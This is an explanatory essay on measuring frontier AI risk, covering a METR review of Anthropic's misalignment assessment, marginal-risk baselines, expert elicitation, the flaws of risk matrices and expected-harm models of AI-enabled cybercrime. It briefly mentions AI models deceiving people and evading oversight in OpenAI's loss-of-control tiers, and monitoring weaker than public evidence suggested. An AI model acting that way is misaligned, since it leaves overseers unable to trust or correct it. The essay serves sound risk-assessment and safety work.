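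Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

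The reviewers therefore accepted the word without accepting much of the case for it. Their reason also limits how long the word can be trusted, because a model being safe for lack of capability is little evidence that the next, more capable one will be safe. The rating covered models as of 15 July 2026, and extending it to later models would require a new assessment.

The reviewers' agreement is modest evidence for the "low" rating. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. More importantly, they weren't confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Suppose reviewers would endorse "low" 90% of the time when it is true and 60% when it is false. Someone who was 70% confident in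 the rating before reading the review should be about 78% confident afterwards.

METR had much more access when it reviewed a different part of the August report, on the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR's staff agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because the threshold concerns how much the models can speed up research, while "low" describes the chance of a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support a rating of "very low" for the same danger, citing problems with the size, framing and calibration of survey evidence.

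### More likely than what

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, and the three leading companies use different baselines for biological weapons. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's is what a team could do "with access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

The companies apply these baselines to somewhat different events, so the invented example below uses a single event, a biological attack that kills more than a thousand people. With a new model on the market, the yearly probability of such an attack is 40 in 10,000.

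| Baseline | Yearly chance under the baseline | Added by the new model | New chance as a multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | 10 in 10,000 | 30 in 10,000 | 4.0 |
| Tools of 2021 | 11 in 10,000 | 29 in 10,000 | 3.6 |
| Best models of 2023 | 15 in 10,000 | 25 in 10,000 | 2.7 |
| Models on sale today | 38 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 1.05 |

A company that promised never to double the risk would have to withhold the model under any of the first three baselines, but under the fourth it could release the model and truthfully describe the added risk as small.

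The fourth baseline moves, because each release becomes part of the comparison for the next. If each new model raises the yearly risk by 10% over what is already on sale, no single release looks significant, but after twenty releases the risk is 6.7 times what it was at the start. A moving baseline can also result in no company counting a risk. Suppose either of two equally capable models would raise the yearly risk from 10 to 40 in 10,000, and having both is no worse than having one. Each company can then correctly calculate that its own model adds nothing to a world that already has the other, even though the two models together have added 30 in 10,000.

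A fixed baseline avoids both problems but gets harder to use as it ages. Researchers usually measure uplift by comparing a group given a model with a group that has only the baseline tools. A study run today with 2021 tools would need a search engine without AI answers and volunteers who haven't already learned the relevant biology from a chatbot. Once every new model far exceeds the baseline, the comparison no longer helps a company decide which models need stronger safeguards.

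OpenAI mixes dated and undated baselines in its governance framework. A model in the lowest tier for biology offers minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines". A model in the next tier gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. As public information improves, partly because of AI, a model could fit both descriptions.

The simplest fix is to publish the total as well as the increment, as in the second and third columns of the table. Anthropic commits to something close to this. Its reports must analyse the absolute risk remaining from each threat, and it promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. Measuring the increment does not settle whether a small one is a good reason to go ahead.

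### Asking experts for probabilities

These probabilities have to come from experts because there is so little history to calculate them from. The study by Murray, Barrett and their colleagues is among the most detailed efforts so far to collect such estimates. It treated AI uplift in cyberattacks as a rise in both attempts and success.

The researchers built nine risk models, each covering a different kind of attack. They split every attack into steps, following MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, so that experts could answer narrower questions. A security professional may have a useful opinion on how often a certain type of criminal gets past a certain type of defence, whereas the likelihood of a catastrophic cyberattack is nearly impossible to estimate directly. Experts estimated how each factor in the risk models would change if criminals had an AI model that could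 solve tasks of a given difficulty from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

The nine human experts took part in a Delphi study. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts, which makes it easier to produce many estimates, but it is unclear whether a model's estimates are as good as a professional's. Finally, they combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the range the experts consider plausible and calculates the result. This produces a spread of results instead of a single one.

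The experts disagreed far more about attackers and attempts than about probabilities, and an example with Kestrel shows why this matters. Suppose a panel is 90% sure that the success rate lies between 2% and 8%, and 90% sure that criminals will make between 500 and 18,000 attempts a year. If the two are independent and lognormal (each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by any given factor), the middle estimate is 120 successful attacks a year, with a 90% range of about 18 to 820. If the panel then learned that the success rate was exactly 4%, the range would shrink only to about 20 to 720. A study of how many criminals would use Kestrel would therefore narrow the forecast far more than further tests of its hacking ability.

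In the same example, the median estimate is 120, but the mean is about 237 because a few simulated years with very many attacks pull it up. A company that reported only one of these figures would need to specify which.

Elicitation works less well for rare catastrophes. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They all considered the same event over the same period and spent months exchanging arguments, but the median AI expert still put the chance at 3%, and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record on earlier questions) at 0.38%. Averaging the two gives 1.7%, while the geometric mean, which some researchers prefer for probabilities, gives 1.1%. Neither average resolves the disagreement, and reporting only an average would hide it.

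### A single number or a range

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that companies should publish numerical risk estimates. They reviewed five frameworks dating from 2023 to 2025 and found that none provided for estimating any probabilities. They say a company should estimate the chance that it fails to anticipate a dangerous capability, the chance that its tests miss one, and the risk left after all its safeguards. They point out that NASA frequently publishes both its estimated probability of catastrophic failure and the probability at which it would halt. They expect critics to attack the companies' estimates and regard that as the purpose of publishing them.

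Companies also arguably can't avoid putting a number on the probability of a loss. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would eliminate the chance of a $1 billion loss. If the company cares only about its average costs, the safeguard is worth buying when the yearly chance of the loss is above 1%. A company that understands this and declines to buy is acting as if the chance were below 1%, even if its staff say the risk can't be quantified.

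However, a single number can make a risk seem better understood than it is. Executives may treat "0.7%" the same way whether it came from an afternoon's guesswork or a study of 10,000 cases, because the figure is identical.

The argument from decisions also proves less than it seems to. Declining the safeguard shows only that the company treats the chance as below 1%, which is an inequality and not an estimate. Often a range is enough to settle which side of the line the truth is on:

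| Estimated yearly chance of the loss | Buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.5% | no |
| 2% to 8% | yes |
| 0.2% to 5% | the range doesn't settle it |

In the first two cases, a company would gain nothing by insisting on a single figure. In the third, it needs either better evidence or a rule for choosing under ambiguity.

Philosophers and statisticians call such a range an imprecise probability, meaning a set of probabilities, with a lower and an upper limit, that represents a person's opinion. One interpretation uses a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The lower probability is the most the person would pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the least they would accept for selling one. Someone with a precise probability of 3% would buy below three cents and sell above it, while someone with a range of 0.2% to 5% would do neither between 0.2 and 5 cents, because they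 don't think the evidence supports either side of the bet. Kestrel's range of 18 to 820 is different because it came from a full probability distribution and therefore has a definite mean.

Adam Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), offers a well-known objection to using a range of probabilities. Suppose your probability for some event ranges from 10% to 80%, and somebody offers you two bets in succession. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. At 80%, the first bet loses $5 on average, and at 10%, the second loses $7.50, so if you are cautious you may refuse each of them. Yet taking both would gain you $5 whether or not the event happened. With any single probability, you would accept at least one.

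A defender of ranges can reply that a person who knows both bets are coming should evaluate them as a pair, and the pair is obviously good. That seems arithmetically right to me, but it is a problem for a company that reviews its models one at a time, because applying a cautious rule to each decision separately can produce a bad set of decisions.

A company that wants to be cautious also needs a rule for how to do so. The simplest is to act on the highest probability in the range, which would mean buying the safeguard in the third case. Whoever sets the upper limit then effectively makes the decision. Upper limits of 5% and 0.9% lead to opposite choices, even if everyone agrees on the most likely value, so a company that uses this rule has to justify the top of its range at least as carefully as the middle.

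Another advantage of ranges over words is that people can check them. If a panel gives 90% ranges for a hundred quantities, about ninety of the true values should fall inside. A company could score its experts this way on the number of attacks each quarter, or on how often its monitors catch a planted violation. It can't score them on a catastrophe that might happen once in a century, so the best available evidence about an expert's estimate of 0.5% is that expert's accuracy on more frequent events.

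## Risk matrices and how they misrank

A company that has roughly estimated the likelihood and severity of each of its risks still has to decide which to address first. Many industries use a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a priority to each combination of likelihood and severity categories. It appeals to AI developers because it doesn't require exact probabilities, which they have trouble defending, but it can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

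### How a matrix works

To build a matrix, a team divides likelihood and severity into bands, labels each band, and colours every cell. In the oil and gas industry, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), green usually means acceptable, yellow means monitor and reduce if possible, and red means unacceptable without mitigation. The team then lists what could go wrong, places each event in a cell, and deals with the events in red cells first.

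This grid comes from the US military standard MIL-STD-882C, which Krisper reproduces:

| | Negligible | Marginal | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Medium | High | High | High |
| Probable | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Occasional | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Remote | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Improbable | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Krisper retells an example about two fuel leaks. One machine spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably count as frequent. The risk matrix rates the first leak Medium because an ounce is negligible, and the second High because ten pounds is marginal or critical. Yet over a week the first machine loses 52.5 pounds of fuel, more than five times as much as the second.

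The same confusion could arise with Kestrel, the invented hacking model. Without safeguards, its users carry out 120 successful attacks a year, each causing $5 million in damage. If the company considers $5 million negligible, these attacks rate Medium. A 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion attack on a power grid would be remote but catastrophic, so it rates High. Yet the smaller attacks cause an average of $600 million in damage a year, compared with $100 million for the power grid attack. The company might have good reasons to fear the single disaster more, but it should then state that preference, because the matrix's colours don't show it.

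### Cox's three conditions

The best-known critique, Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), compares a matrix's ratings with risk calculated as probability times severity, where both axes run from 0 to 1. Cox proposed three conditions for a sensible matrix, which the project management blog Eight to Late explains in *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*.

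- **Weak consistency:** every hazard in a red cell is a larger risk than every hazard in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** if a hazard's likelihood and severity both rise, it can't go from green to red without passing through an intermediate colour.
- **Consistent colouring:** equal risks get equal colours. No grid can fully achieve this, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

Hazards with the same risk, say 0.2, lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a higher severity needs a lower likelihood to give the same product. The borders between cells are horizontal and vertical, so a curve of equal risk crosses any edge that two cells share, and each cell contains some hazards above the curve and some below it. In a weakly consistent matrix, a red cell therefore can't share an edge with a green one, so the matrix needs at least three colours.

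Nor can a red cell be in the lowest row or the lowest column. Those bands reach down to zero, so every cell in them contains hazards with almost no risk. Cox proved that all three conditions together require the lowest row and column to be entirely green, and the next row and column to contain no red. For a three-colour grid with four bands on each axis, only one colouring is left:

| Likelihood | Lowest severity | Second | Third | Highest severity |
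|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | green | yellow | red | red |
| Third | green | yellow | red | red |
| Second | green | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| Lowest | green | green | green | green |

The military grid breaks the betweenness condition because a Low cell touches a High cell diagonally at three corners. For example, a hazard at the top of both the "remote" and "marginal" ranges is Low, but a slight increase in both likelihood and severity makes it "occasional" and "critical", which is High.

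If the four likelihood bands are equally wide, the lowest covers everything up to 25%, so the correct colouring makes a 20% chance of the worst outcome on the scale green. A company could make its lowest band much narrower, but the colour of a rare catastrophe would then depend on where the company set that band's upper limit.

Even a correctly coloured matrix guarantees only that red risks are larger than green ones. A yellow hazard can be a smaller risk than a green one or a larger risk than a red one, and the matrix does not rank hazards of the same colour. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid above, a randomly chosen pair contains one red and one green only 22% of the time (2 × 4/16 × 7/16). With three bands on each axis, the figure is 12%. Cox says a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs, and gives less than 10% as an example.

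### A reversal on a two-by-two grid

Even the smallest risk matrix can rank two hazards in the wrong order. With each axis divided at 0.5, the matrix rates a hazard low if it falls in the lower half of both axes, high if it falls in the upper half of both, and medium otherwise.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 0.375 | low | 0.141 |
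| B | 0.10 | 0.65 | medium | 0.065 |

Hazard A is more than twice as large a risk as hazard B, but the matrix gives it a lower rating. B's severity is just above the threshold for a higher category, and the matrix treats it the same as any other severity in that category. B's very low likelihood also reduces its rating no more than A's moderate likelihood reduces A's.

Such reversals aren't always common. If likelihood and severity are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the grid misorders only about 8% of the pairs of hazards it rates differently. The problem is much worse when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe hazards tend to be rarer.

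*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) gives the formula behind Cox's theoretical example, in which a hazard's frequency equals a constant minus its severity. Hazards A and B both fit this formula with a constant of 0.75. Hazards that fit it and have a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 are rated low, and their risks range from 0.125 to 0.141. The rest are rated medium, with risks below 0.125. Every medium hazard is therefore a smaller risk than every low one. Using the ratings to order a low and a medium hazard would always give the wrong answer, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

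But negative correlation alone doesn't produce this result. With a constant of 1.25, the same grid rates some hazards medium and others high, and every high hazard is a larger risk than every medium one. The outcome depends on where the hazards fall relative to the dividing lines. A company can't tell from the colours whether the grid has ranked its hazards correctly, and if it has good enough numbers to check, it could multiply them instead of using the grid.

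Frequency and severity are likely to be negatively correlated for catastrophes. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this in many, if not most, uses of the matrix, because risk managers have worked to make the most serious hazards rare. AI misuse arguably has a similar pattern, since fraud is frequent but much less severe than an engineered pandemic, which would be rare.

Vatanpour and colleagues also tested a matrix on Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 for twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). Even so, the matrix ranked the real infections correctly, with every medium risk larger than every low one. Reversals appeared only after the researchers added four invented infections based on a curve fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these as medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, but rated a real virus with a risk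 of 3 as low.

This is only partly reassuring, because the real infections fell only into the low and medium categories, which left the upper half of the matrix untested, and the researchers had assigned the severities by judgement, in powers of ten. The low category also contained risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. Cox uses the term "range compression" for giving very different risks the same rating.

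### How engineers use matrices

The most detailed review of matrices in practice comes from the petroleum industry. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel searched a database of engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They excluded 120 published before 2000 and kept the 68 others that both recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one. Removing papers that repeated the same example left 30. Their sample shows what advocates of matrices publish, which may be better or worse than what companies do day to day.

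According to the JPT summary, most of the papers coloured their matrices inconsistently. For instance, some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. The reviewers also found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

Another problem was the direction of the scores. Of the 30 papers, 25 gave higher scores to worse outcomes and five gave lower scores to worse outcomes. This sounds harmless, but if a team multiplies the scores, it can change which risk comes first. Suppose hazard C is in the lowest of five likelihood bands and the highest of five severity bands, and hazard D is in the middle of both:

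| Scoring | C | D | Worse hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 is worst | 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 3 = 9 | D, with the higher product |
| 1 is worst | 5 × 1 = 5 | 3 × 3 = 9 | C, with the lower product |

Thomas and his co-authors also varied the limits of the bands and found that a small change could reorder the risks under some scoring systems. No standard says where the limits should go, so many engineers use the ones in their company's manual.

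The top severity band of a risk matrix is a particular weakness because it often has no upper limit. In one example, a loss of $5 million to $20 million scores 5 and anything larger scores 6. A loss of $50 billion, about the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo oil well blowout, would score the same as one of $21 million. An AI company worried about catastrophes would have most of its important risks in that band.

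### How people read them

Even a well-designed matrix is useful only if people read it correctly. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they do in two randomised online experiments with members of the British public. Participants saw one or two imaginary flood risks and answered 18 questions that required comparing them, such as which risk a local government had reduced the most.

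In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw either a short text or one of three matrices. The average scores were close:

| Format | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Text only | 7.21 |
| Matrix with square cells | 7.20 |
| Standard matrix | 7.60 |
| Matrix with cells that grow towards the high end | 7.75 |

Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than the text, and the improvement was small.

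The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, tested the labels on the axes. Each category represented a likelihood or impact five times that of the category before. Some people saw the categories labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Average scores were 7.61 with the ordinary labels and 10.39 with the fivefold labels. People could read a few answers directly off the fivefold labels, but the benefit remained substantial when the researchers left those questions out.

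This improvement is easy to make, and companies that use a matrix with multiplying bands should probably adopt it. Still, participants with the better labels got only about 58% of the comparisons right. Safety staff might do better, since people who already knew risk matrices performed comparatively well with the standard format. But the participants compared only two risks at a time, and a real matrix may contain dozens.

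The colours in a risk matrix also bias the people who use it. A leaflet from Cambridge University's Winton Centre reports that people favoured actions that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to do so. The centre recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them. At an AI company, this bias could lead people to choose a small safeguard that turns a borderline red risk yellow over a large one that halves a severe risk but leaves it red.

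### Matrices as an aid to discussion

Defenders of risk matrices tend to value the discussion they prompt more than the ratings. In *What's right with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2017) argues that matrices promote robust discussion, keep workshops on track and direct attention to the most important risks. He thinks it hardly matters whether a top-ten risk is third or fourth. He would use a matrix only alongside precise descriptions of each risk and some cost-benefit comparison, and he believes most of the flaws arise when people use the matrix alone. Talbot isn't a neutral judge, since he helped build a commercial risk platform and invites readers to make their own matrix with it, but Vatanpour and colleagues similarly conclude that matrices should inform decisions, not determine them.

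The experiments tested individuals answering questions alone, not teams in a workshop, so they don't refute this defence, but no study described here supports it either. A company could test the defence by giving some safety teams a matrix and others a list of numerical ranges for the same risks, then comparing which hazards they spotted and which safeguards they chose.

Even a good discussion may not correct some of the flaws, such as everyone in the room misreading a five-step scale as evenly spaced. Talbot also wrongly claims that adding and multiplying the scores give the same priorities. A hazard scoring 1 and 5 has a larger sum than one scoring 2 and 3 (6 against 5) but a smaller product (5 against 6).

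Talbot's reply on budgets is stronger. Cox objects that companies can't allocate resources well from a matrix's categories, and Talbot answers that matrices were never meant for that. Suppose Kestrel's company has $30 million to spend. It could reduce a red risk of $200 million a year by 10%, saving $20 million a year, or a yellow risk of $100 million a year by 80%, saving $80 million a year. Reducing the yellow risk is the better use of the money, but the colours don't show how much each safeguard would achieve. Talbot would agree that the company needs a separate calculation.

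The international standards body ISO, quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, also lists as a limitation that risks in a matrix can't be aggregated, so no number of low risks adds up to a medium one. A model with thirty low risks could look as safe as a model with one.

### When categories can be added

Adding category numbers is legitimate if the numbers are really rounded logarithms. Suppose that each likelihood band starts at ten times the probability of the band below, and each severity band at ten times the harm. A hazard at the bottom of likelihood band *i* and severity band *j* then has

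risk = constant × 10^*i* × 10^*j* = constant × 10^(*i* + *j*)

Adding one to the sum multiplies the risk by ten, so the sum tracks the product of probability and harm. This works because the bands come from probabilities and amounts of harm, which can be multiplied. It doesn't work for categories that are only ranked, such as "minor" and "major".

The result is still approximate because a hazard can be anywhere in its band. It may be up to ten times as likely and up to ten times as severe as the lower limits suggest, which has three consequences:

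- If two sums differ by two or more, the hazard with the higher sum is always the larger risk.
- If they differ by one, the order can be wrong. This happens about once in 24 times if hazards are spread evenly within the bands on a logarithmic scale.
- If they are equal, one risk can still be almost a hundred times as large as the other.

The bands also need the same width on both axes. If severity rises a hundredfold per band and likelihood only tenfold, each severity step has to count as two likelihood steps. A band with no upper limit breaks this rule, since the harm in it could be any number of times the lower limit.

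The car industry uses a version of this method in the safety standard ISO 26262. Engineers rate a hazard's severity, how often drivers are exposed to it, and how easily they can control it. The three scales are roughly logarithmic, and the sum of the ranks determines how strict the development requirements are. Krisper criticizes the boundaries between ranks. One exposure rank covers situations that occur "a few times a year" for most drivers, and the next covers those that occur once a month or more for an average driver. A situation that arises six times a year could arguably go in either. Changing one borderline rating can lower a hazard from the top safety level to the next, which can halve the development effort.

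### The probabilistic risk assessment tables

A similar scheme now exists for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from nuclear power and aerospace, in which assessors break an accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. Its spreadsheet workbook, an early version in initial user testing, converts a likelihood level and a severity level into a risk level from 0 to 9.

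From level 1 to level 8, each likelihood level covers a tenfold range, ending at a probability between 1 in 10 and certainty. Severity has six levels, whose lower limits for deaths and damage are:

| Severity level | Deaths | Increase in deaths from the level below | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2 | 20 | 20 times | $200 million | $10 million |
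| 3 | 700 | 35 times | $7 billion | $10 million |
| 4 | 40,000 | 57 times | $40 billion | $1 million |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 88 times | $35 trillion | $10 million |
| 6 | 500 million | 143 times | $400 trillion | $0.8 million |

The severity bands get wider at every step because Wisakanto and colleagues wanted to reflect how harm can cascade through society. So the level numbers can't simply be added. These four combinations all have a sum of 8, but multiplying their lower limits gives very different numbers of expected deaths:

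| Likelihood level | Severity level | Expected deaths | Risk level in the workbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.07 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 50 | 6 |

Wisakanto and colleagues avoid the problem by looking up each combination of likelihood and severity levels in a table instead of adding the levels. If every hazard is at the lower limits of its bands, the table's risk levels mostly rise with expected deaths. In the largest exception, a hazard at likelihood level 5 and severity level 5 has 350 expected deaths and a risk level of 6, while a hazard at likelihood level 8 and severity level 3 has only 70 expected deaths but a risk level of 7.

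That is a fivefold error, which is small on a scale that covers such a wide range, but the width of the bands can make the error far larger. The cell with 350 expected deaths at its lower limits has 500,000 at its upper limits (a probability of 1 in 1,000 and 500 million deaths). A hazard near the top of that cell would still rank below the hazard with 70 expected deaths. The workbook is therefore better at separating trivial risks from extreme ones than at ordering serious risks. Assessors who can estimate a probability and a death toll more precisely than the bands do would do well to record those estimates next to the level.

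The workbook also handles different kinds of harm more openly than most laws and frameworks do. Wisakanto and colleagues started with deaths and translated them into other harms meant to be equally bad, so dividing the dollar damage at each level by the deaths gives an exchange rate they intended. That rate is $10 million per death at four of the six levels. At the first four levels, one death also equals about 300 people out of work for a year or more, which puts a year of unemployment at roughly $33,000.

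Two entries in the table look like mistakes. The level 4 loss is $40 billion, but $400 billion would fit the pattern. The level 5 unemployment figure is 15,000 people, fewer than the 200,000 at level 3. The first mistake could change a rating. A $50 billion loss counts as level 4, although at $10 million per death it equals 5,000 deaths, which is level 3. If its probability were between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, its risk level would be 6 instead of 5.

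The low figure at level 6 probably has a different cause. At $10 million per death, 500 million deaths would equal $5,000 trillion in property damage, far more than the world's total wealth, so the exchange rate can't hold at that scale.

The workbook gives only examples for harms such as riots and wars. It places martial law at the same level as 700 deaths but has no calculation behind this. Someone who thinks martial law is much worse would have to dispute the example itself, because there is no conversion rate to correct.

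When several scenarios concern the same part of a model, the workbook reports the highest risk level instead of an average. Taking the highest level is sound even if the levels are only ordinal, but one scenario at level 7 gives the same result as fifty. A separate grid in the workbook shows the number of scenarios in each cell, and a decision-maker should look at both the grid and the highest level.

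### Matrices in the EU Code and company frameworks

Companies can express their estimates as a matrix, a score, a probability distribution or another adequate format under the EU Code of Practice's measure on estimating systemic risk, as published on the Future of Life Institute site. One of its examples pairs a word for probability with a word for impact, and another pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros.

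If a matrix gives a probability of 1% to 5% and damage of €1 billion to €10 billion, a regulator can work out that the expected damage is between €10 million and €500 million. The regulator can't do this with a matrix that only says "unlikely" and "high". The Code accepts both formats, although under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art". Given Cox's results, a company that submits a purely verbal matrix should have to explain why it couldn't provide ranges.

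OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly choose their responses to cyber, biological and AI research risks by capability level. Their thresholds for these risks have no separate likelihood axis, so none is explicitly a risk matrix. xAI's limit on benchmark answers instead uses a single test score.

A company that looks up safeguards avoids the kind of reversal in Cox's example because it doesn't combine two ratings. Its labels can still compress the range, since a model that barely reaches Critical gets the same label as one far beyond it, just as a $21 million loss and a $50 billion loss share the top band of an oil company's matrix.

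Some thresholds combine ranked categories of likelihood and severity without showing the full matrix. Google DeepMind's tracked level for biological and similar weapons refers to a "material" risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm". This pairs a likelihood word with a severity word, so it is in effect one cell of a matrix. Readers can't see how the company would treat the neighbouring cells, such as a slight risk of severe harm.

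OpenAI's exploratory tiers for loss of control combine two other ranked qualities, a model's skill and its ability to evade oversight. The descriptions cover only models whose skill and evasion rise together. A model that outperforms the best experts but deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests would have the skill of Tier 3 and the evasion of Tier 1. If a tier requires both qualities, this model stays in Tier 1 with models that are below expert level. A full grid with three grades of each quality would have nine cells. OpenAI has described three, and would have to decide how to treat the other six if it drew the grid.

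## Expected harm as a common unit

A company that can estimate the probability of each possible outcome and the amount of harm it would cause doesn't need a matrix. It can multiply the two for each outcome and add the results to get the expected harm. The total can include fraud, blackouts and stolen data as long as all of them are measured in dollars. The hard parts are estimating the inputs and deciding whether average harm is the right thing to limit.

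### Working back from a limit on risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies derive their capability thresholds from a limit on risk. A company would first set the limit, such as a maximum percentage-point increase in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage. It would then build a risk model of how an AI model's capabilities could lead to that harm, and use it to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold against which the company tests its models. US nuclear regulators also use risk limits indirectly, to help decide which safety measures to require.

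The main attraction of expected harm is that it measures different risks in the same unit. A company that writes separate capability thresholds for cyber and biology may unintentionally accept very different amounts of risk from each. With a common unit, it can set both limits at the same level and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. American regulators did something similar for rocket launches. They used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), but in 2016 they replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An operator with little toxic risk can now run a bit more risk from debris.

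A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to look at its estimate and then decide the risk is acceptable. But the company can still be tempted to skew the estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps, so that nobody estimates the final figure directly. They also think risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds and release decisions but not determine either, because current estimates are too unreliable to use alone.

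Developers have been slow to adopt expected harm as a common unit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 7% for setting its risk tolerance, because its framework only implied a limit through capability thresholds. The reviewers advised stating the most risk the company would accept in each domain, ideally as a probability and a severity.

### Six steps to a yearly figure

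The proposal depends on having a usable risk model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to build one. For each pathway to harm,

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The total is the sum over all pathways, and the AI model's contribution is the total with it minus the total without it. The figures for Kestrel came from this formula with a single pathway. The full method has six steps:

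1. Choose scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. For cyberattacks, the researchers' lists allow 560 combinations, which they cut to a representative few.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the steps of the attack and the damage.
3. Estimate every quantity for a world without AI, mostly from past incidents.
4. Choose indicators of how much an AI model could help, usually benchmarks. The best models must still be well short of full marks, researchers must accept the benchmark as meaningful, and its tasks must resemble the attack.
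5. Ask experts what each quantity would become if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation, to get the probability that yearly damage exceeds a given amount.

To check the third step, the researchers gave an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning, and he objected to all three. The fifth step takes the most effort. One scenario can require up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the type of attack.

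The steps of an attack can combine in two ways. If an attacker has to break in (60%) and then spread through the network (50%), the chance of doing both is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. If the attacker can break in either by phishing (40%) or through a software flaw (30%), and tries both independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.6 × 0.7), or 58%.

Most risk models treat their inputs as independent. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, this is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Checking every pair of inputs for a link is laborious, since ten inputs make 45 pairs, but ignoring the links can bias the answer. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with 1,000 attempts and a 2% success rate, the other with 3,000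 attempts and a 6% success rate. The number of successful attacks is 20 or 180, an average of 100, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives only 80. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they left out this link between the success rate and the number of people who try.

The risk models also leave out scenarios. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many of the models may in effect produce lower bounds on risk, which can help a company choose between safeguards but are a poor basis for a safety limit. A company knows enough to stop if the lower bound is over the limit, but it learns very little if the bound is under the limit, because the missing scenarios could bring the total risk over it.

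### $67.9 billion of extra cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview and released to the public through an online interface. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on surveys of British businesses and American individuals, scaled up to the world, and on global cybersecurity spending. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

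They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. One is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a company's systems and demand payment. Without AI, they assume

50,000 attempts × 0.50 × $4 million = $100 billion a year

They then assume that the model adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of these succeed, since Mythos Preview completed the 32-step test range in 6 of 10 tries:

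5,000 attempts × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

Repeating this for all ten kinds gives the total. The tiers run from unskilled criminals to states:

| Tier | Attacks | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
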